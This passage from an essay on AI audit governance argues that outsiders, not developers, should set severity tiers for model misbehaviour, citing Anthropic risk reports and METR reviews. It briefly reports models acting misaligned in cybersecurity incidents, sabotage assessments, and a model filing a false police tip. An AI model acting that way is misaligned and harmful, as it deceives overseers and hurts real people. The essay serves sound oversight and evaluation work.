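### Who sets the tiers

Moving one behaviour from severe to moderate can turn a failed audit into a pass, and the company that would lose money from a delay usually chooses the tier. A developer can also misjudge severity unintentionally. In July, Anthropic described its cybersecurity incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour misaligned, and it said that it should have avoided such strong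 claims about what Claude believed. A severity tier assigned in July would probably have been too low.

Outside reviewers can help, depending on the terms of the review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested how well Mythos 5.2 does AI research. METR was not paid for the work, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing and the conclusions didn't change. For the cybersecurity incidents, METR had much wider access, including transcripts from outside the period in question and employees who could share confidential information.

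Reviewers can also agree with a verdict while doubting the case for it. When METR and an internal Anthropic team reviewed the conclusions about sabotage in an earlier Anthropic risk assessment, both agreed with the assessed level of risk but questioned some of the evidence and arguments. Fixed tiers and separate results would make it easier to see whether such doubts concern a mild behaviour or one that should stop a release.

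Outsiders could approve the tiers before testing begins, and the developer could run most of the tests, since it has the best access to the model. If they disagree about how to grade a behaviour, they can publish the result under both grades. People who would bear the harm should also have a say. Anthropic put the false police tip among incidents with minimal impact, but the Philadelphia police responded that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

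No regulator currently imposes a common set of tiers. The EU's code of practice asks companies to define their own. UK AISI wants to help the industry develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute isn't seeking to mandate requirements. For now, a developer that dislikes an outsider's tiers can use its own.
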